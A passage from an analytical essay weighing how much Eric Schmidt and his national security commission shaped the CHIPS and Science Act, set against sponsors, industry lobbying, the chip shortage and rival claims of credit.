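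| 1 October 2021 | The commission closes | |
| 1 February 2022 | Letter to the leaders of Congress | A similar group, again with Schmidt and Work |
| 21 March 2022 | Panel on chips and national security | The Commerce Department's, with Schmidt as a guest |
| 20 June 2022 | Article in the Wall Street Journal | Schmidt and Graham Allison, a Harvard professor |

Schmidt (2021), in *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, asked the Senate committee for a national chip strategy, a 40% refundable tax credit, grants for fabs and another $12 billion for research. He said he was speaking in his "personal capacity", but he urged the senators to adopt the commission's recommendations, due out the following week. Some senators already wanted to fund the chip programmes. The Foundation for American Innovation reported at the time that fifteen of them, from both parties, had recently written to the White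 House asking for help finding the money.

Schmidt and Work signed the April letter as commissioners, but its requests differed from the commission's. The signatories wanted $14 billion for chip research over ten years, whereas the commission had recently asked for $12 billion over five. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) publicly joined their appeal, according to Semiconductor Digest. A day earlier, Cornyn, Warner and some 70 other members of Congress had sent Biden their own request for chip money. They mentioned a competitiveness package the Senate was already putting together.

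The statement in June came a day after the Senate had passed USICA, so it could have influenced only the House.

Schmidt and Work signed the February 2022 letter as commissioners, four months after the commission closed. In March the Commerce Department's *Bipartisan National Security Experts Urge Congress to Pass Competitiveness Legislation* gave Schmidt the same title. The title probably helped, since a commissioner sounds more disinterested than a technology investor.

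But other people were more prominent than Schmidt on both occasions. Martina's (2022) Reuters report on the letter led with Leon Panetta, a former Democratic defence secretary, and Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's former national security adviser. Axios' *Trump officials enlisted on China competition bill* (2022) reported that the Biden administration organised the March panel to bring in veterans of the Trump administration, hoping they would make the bill look less partisan.

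According to Bloomberg's *Eric Schmidt Urges US to Lean on TSMC, Samsung for Chip Security* (2022), Schmidt and Allison warned in their June article that the United States "can't spend its way out of this predicament." They said that, in addition to the subsidies, it should press TSMC and Samsung to build more American fabs.

At least one supporter of the bill used this work. Cass (2022), in *Pass the CHIPS, Please*, listed the commission's final report and the Schmidt–Allison article among several publications that had made the case for chip subsidies well, along with a Pentagon review and a Reagan Institute report. The office of McCaul, a Republican, reissued the piece five days before the Senate vote, when votes could still change. McCaul himself had already been sponsoring the subsidies since June 2020.

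### The Tech Transparency Project's evidence

The Tech Transparency Project assembled most of the public record of Schmidt's campaign. Its article is reliable about much of what he and his associates did, but less reliable about whether any of it changed the law.

The group obtained emails showing that Gilman Louie, one of the commissioners, discussed a project with a White House science adviser in the summer of 2021. The adviser had worked for the commission, whose former staff Schmidt called "emissaries". The project was America's Frontier Fund, not the chip bill. The fund paid a law firm at least $140,000 for lobbying in 2022, but a spokesperson said the fund "did not lobby" for the act's passage.

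Elsewhere the group infers influence from contact. It says Schmidt "appeared to make inroads" with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, on the grounds that she spoke at a commission summit in July 2021 and later invited him to her panel. But Raimondo's department would run the chip programmes, so she had her own reasons to want the money. AP (2022) reported that, by her count, she also held 250 meetings about the bill with businesses and outside groups, and roughly 300 meetings or calls with lawmakers.

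The article also notes that Schumer reintroduced the Endless Frontier Act a week after the April 2021 letter. The timing can't show that the letter prompted him, because the Senate was already assembling its package. Schmidt's praise for a 1945 report called *Science – The Endless Frontier* in a 2017 article is also weak evidence for the suggestion that he inspired the bill's title. The report was famous, and anyone writing a science bill might have borrowed from it.

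The Tech Transparency Project mistakenly counts the $52 billion in chip money as a core provision of the Endless Frontier Act. Because Schumer had taken Schmidt's advice on that bill, the mistake makes Schmidt look like an early source of the fab subsidies. But even when Schumer reintroduced the bill in April 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Applauds Introduction of Endless Frontier Act to Advance U.S. Technology Leadership* (2021) described it as a measure to fund science and technology. The chip programmes came from Cornyn and Warner's bill, and the Project's article mentions neither senator.

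The article also charged that Schmidt stood to profit. His family foundation held shares in TSMC, Micron and other chip companies. His spokesperson replied that he had "volunteered his time" to government committees under both parties and had met all disclosure requirements. The holdings are a reason to ask why he campaigned for the act, but they have no bearing on whether he succeeded.

### The sponsors and TSMC

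Cornyn and Warner had persuaded the Senate to support chip subsidies in principle by late July 2020, about when the commission first endorsed their bill. According to Cass, senators voted 96–4 to add a version of it to the defence bill. Although the vote committed them to a programme but not to funding it, few can have objected to the idea of subsidies.

The two senators explained their motives that month at an event that Breaking Defense covered. Cornyn called China the United States' "number-one rival" and cited an estimate that Asia would have 83% of the world's chip manufacturing by 2030. He admitted the plan was "a little bit uncomfortable" for people who believed in free markets. Warner worried about a repeat of 5G, where China had taken the lead in setting international standards. He mentioned AI only as one of several other industries that might get similar help.

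Six years later, Cornyn (2026), in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China*, called the chip laws "fortuitous investments" in the infrastructure that AI needs. If he meant that the benefit to AI was a lucky accident, AI was not his main reason for the bill, which would count against the influence of a commission focused on AI. But many people use "fortuitous" to mean "fortunate", and Cornyn was writing long afterwards to defend his own law. His choice of word also isn't evidence of the other senators' motives. Even if none of the senators cared much about AI, the commission could have swayed them with its arguments about China and Taiwan, which didn't depend on AI.

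In a June 2026 floor speech, Senator John Cornyn said that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross were "the first ones" in the Trump administration to raise the alarm with Congress, before the pandemic (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom*, 2026). As a Republican, he had political reasons to credit them, but his account fits what their departments did in 2020.

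On 15 May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Arizona. Keith Krach, then an under secretary at the State Department, led the negotiations with a colleague from Commerce. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *History of the CHIPS and Science Act* gives his version. The officials promised to do their best to help cover the extra cost of building in America, but warned TSMC that this would "take an act of congress". They then approached Cornyn and Warner, who introduced their bill on 10 June.

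Other evidence supports parts of this story. Calidas and Li also write in *Beyond Rhetoric* that Krach lobbied TSMC and worked closely with the two senators. Cass quotes a Taiwanese official who said that TSMC had started building "because of trust" that Congress would pass the subsidies. But Krach probably overstates his part in the bill itself. The bill came less than four weeks after the announcement and already had a detailed tax credit and several research programmes, so the drafting had probably begun before the announcement. The deal's more lasting effect was to give Congress a large project that relied on the subsidies.

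### The industry, the shortage and Taiwan

The chip industry backed the subsidies from the day the Senate bill was introduced. That afternoon, the Semiconductor Industry Association published *CHIPS for America Act Would Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Innovation* (2020), in which its chair pointed out that only 12% of the world's chipmaking capacity was in the United States.

Cornyn used that number in July 2020, and SIA's study with the Boston Consulting Group repeated it in September. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Ensuring American Leadership in Microelectronics* (2021), a briefing for a hearing that December, took it from the study. The Commerce Department and the White House were still using it in spring 2022. In the House committee, at least, the industry was supplying the facts. The briefing cites several industry publications but not the commission,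 and the witnesses at the hearing included executives from Intel and Micron.

Meanwhile, a chip shortage made the problem visible to voters. Carmakers cancelled orders early in the pandemic and then found that chipmakers had sold the capacity to others. General Motors closed a Kansas City plant from February to September 2021 for lack of chips. A federal survey that autumn found that manufacturers had less than five days' supply of chips on average, down from 40 before the pandemic. The Commerce Department blamed rising car prices for a third of the past year's inflation.

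Writers disagree about how much the chip shortage mattered. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act* attributes the law to the shortage. Cass calls this false, because the sponsors introduced the 2020 bill without mentioning the pandemic or shortages. He is right about where the policy came from, but the shortage could still help explain why Congress later provided the money, after declining to in 2020. Its effect was political, because new fabs take years to build and could not have relieved the shortage.

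The argument for the act closest to the commission's own was that the United States could lose access to Taiwan's chips. More than 90% of the most advanced chips came from the island, and AP reported that many of Biden's aides had attended briefings on what might happen without the bill. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made such scenarios easier to imagine. In April, Raimondo briefed members of Congress from both parties alongside the national security adviser and the deputy defence secretary, according to the White House's *Readout of Congressional Briefing on National Security Impact of Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022).

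The commission had been making this argument since 2020, and some people in Washington took its report seriously. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Northrop that it was not one of those government reports that "go on a shelf". He was talking about the whole report, though, most of which was about AI. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chip industry were also warning about Taiwan, so it's hard to tell how much the commission added.

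### The last six months

By early 2022 both chambers had passed bills with about $52 billion for chips, but they disagreed over the rest of the package, including the House's trade, environmental and worker-aid provisions. Companies and the administration then tried to force a decision.

Intel had announced plans for a large complex of chip factories in Ohio, which Biden praised in his State of the Union address in March. In June the company postponed the first plant because Congress had not passed the bill. GlobalWafers, which makes the silicon discs used to make chips, said its $5 billion Texas project also depended on the bill. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Secretary Raimondo and Defense Secretary Austin Stress National Security Imperative* reproduces a letter in which the two secretaries told Congress that chipmakers needed "concrete in the ground" by the autumn. They warned that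 companies would otherwise build in countries already offering subsidies.

The last obstacle was a dispute over a separate Democratic spending package. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, supported the chip subsidies but threatened to block them unless Democrats dropped that package. He relented after Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat, said on 14 July that he largely opposed it. The Senate passed the chip bill on 27 July. Four hours later Manchin announced a deal to revive much of the spending, and House Republican leaders turned against the chip bill. Twenty-four House Republicans still voted for it, though it would have passed by 219 votes to 211 even if they had all voted no.

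AP's account of these months, based on interviews with 11 administration and congressional officials, mentions neither Schmidt nor the commission. Officials tend to remember their own efforts best, so the omission doesn't prove Schmidt was unimportant. But if he had brought in crucial votes, one of them might well have said so.

Republican support in the Senate hardly changed, going from 19 votes for USICA (Kragie 2021, *Senate Passes Massive Tech, Trade Bill Aimed At China*) to 17 for the final act (Slashdot, *Senate Passes $280 Billion Industrial Policy Bill To Counter China*, quoting the New York Times). The campaigning of 2022 may have kept Republicans from withdrawing their support, but it didn't enlarge the coalition.

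### Competing claims of credit

Schmidt is one of several people and groups credited with the act. ITIF's *Three Cheers for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022* (2022) claims that the think tank played a "pivotal role" in many of the act's main elements. Some of its claims are specific enough to check, such as that ITIF influenced a rule requiring outside partners to pay at least 25% of the cost of certain research institutes. Krach's institute says that his team conceived the Endless Frontier Act in November 2019 and presented it to Schumer and Senator Todd Young. In TechInsights' *Chips and Science Act*, an analyst credits the chief executives of Intel and GlobalFoundries but admits that he "can't prove" it.

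These claims can each be partly true because they often concern different things. Krach's claim is strongest on the TSMC deal and the 2020 bill, ITIF's on details of the science programmes, and the chief executives' on the pressure in 2022. Where the claims overlap, as on the Endless Frontier Act, Schumer could easily have listened to Krach, Schmidt and ITIF.

The people claiming credit also worked together. Krach and Schmidt both signed the February 2022 letter and sat on Raimondo's panel. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, advised SCSP, and three commissioners had cited his work in May 2020. People in such a network can all correctly remember pressing for the same provision even if none of them was essential.

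### Would it have passed without the commission?

The chip subsidies, at least, would probably have passed without the commission. They had sponsors in both parties and near-unanimous support in the Senate before the commission could have had much effect on the vote. The industry and the administration would have pushed for funding anyway, and the chip shortage would still have added to the pressure. Schmidt could also have campaigned without the commission, as he did in 2022, though with a less prestigious title.

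The commission had its best chance to make a difference in the first half of 2021. According to Calidas and Li, the bill's sponsors had failed to win over the appropriations committees in 2020. The commission then published its report and testified, and by June 2021 the Senate had voted for $52 billion. But AP traces the funding effort to a meeting between Biden and lawmakers a month into his presidency. On 24 February, five days before the report came out, Biden signed an order on supply chains and promised to work with Congress on the chip shortage. The commission didn't start the push for funding, but it may have strengthened it.

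ITIF thought the act passed because people understood chips as a matter of national security and supporters could present its other provisions as a matter of scientific leadership. Schumer had been promoting a large increase in research spending since 2019, so the science provisions probably didn't need the commission either.

The bill passed the Senate in July 2022 with 64 votes, four more than it needed to overcome a filibuster, so losing five supporters could have stopped it. A respected report like the commission's might have reassured a few hesitant Republicans that the subsidies were a security measure rather than a gift to profitable companies. Without it, Congress might have approved the money later or approved less.
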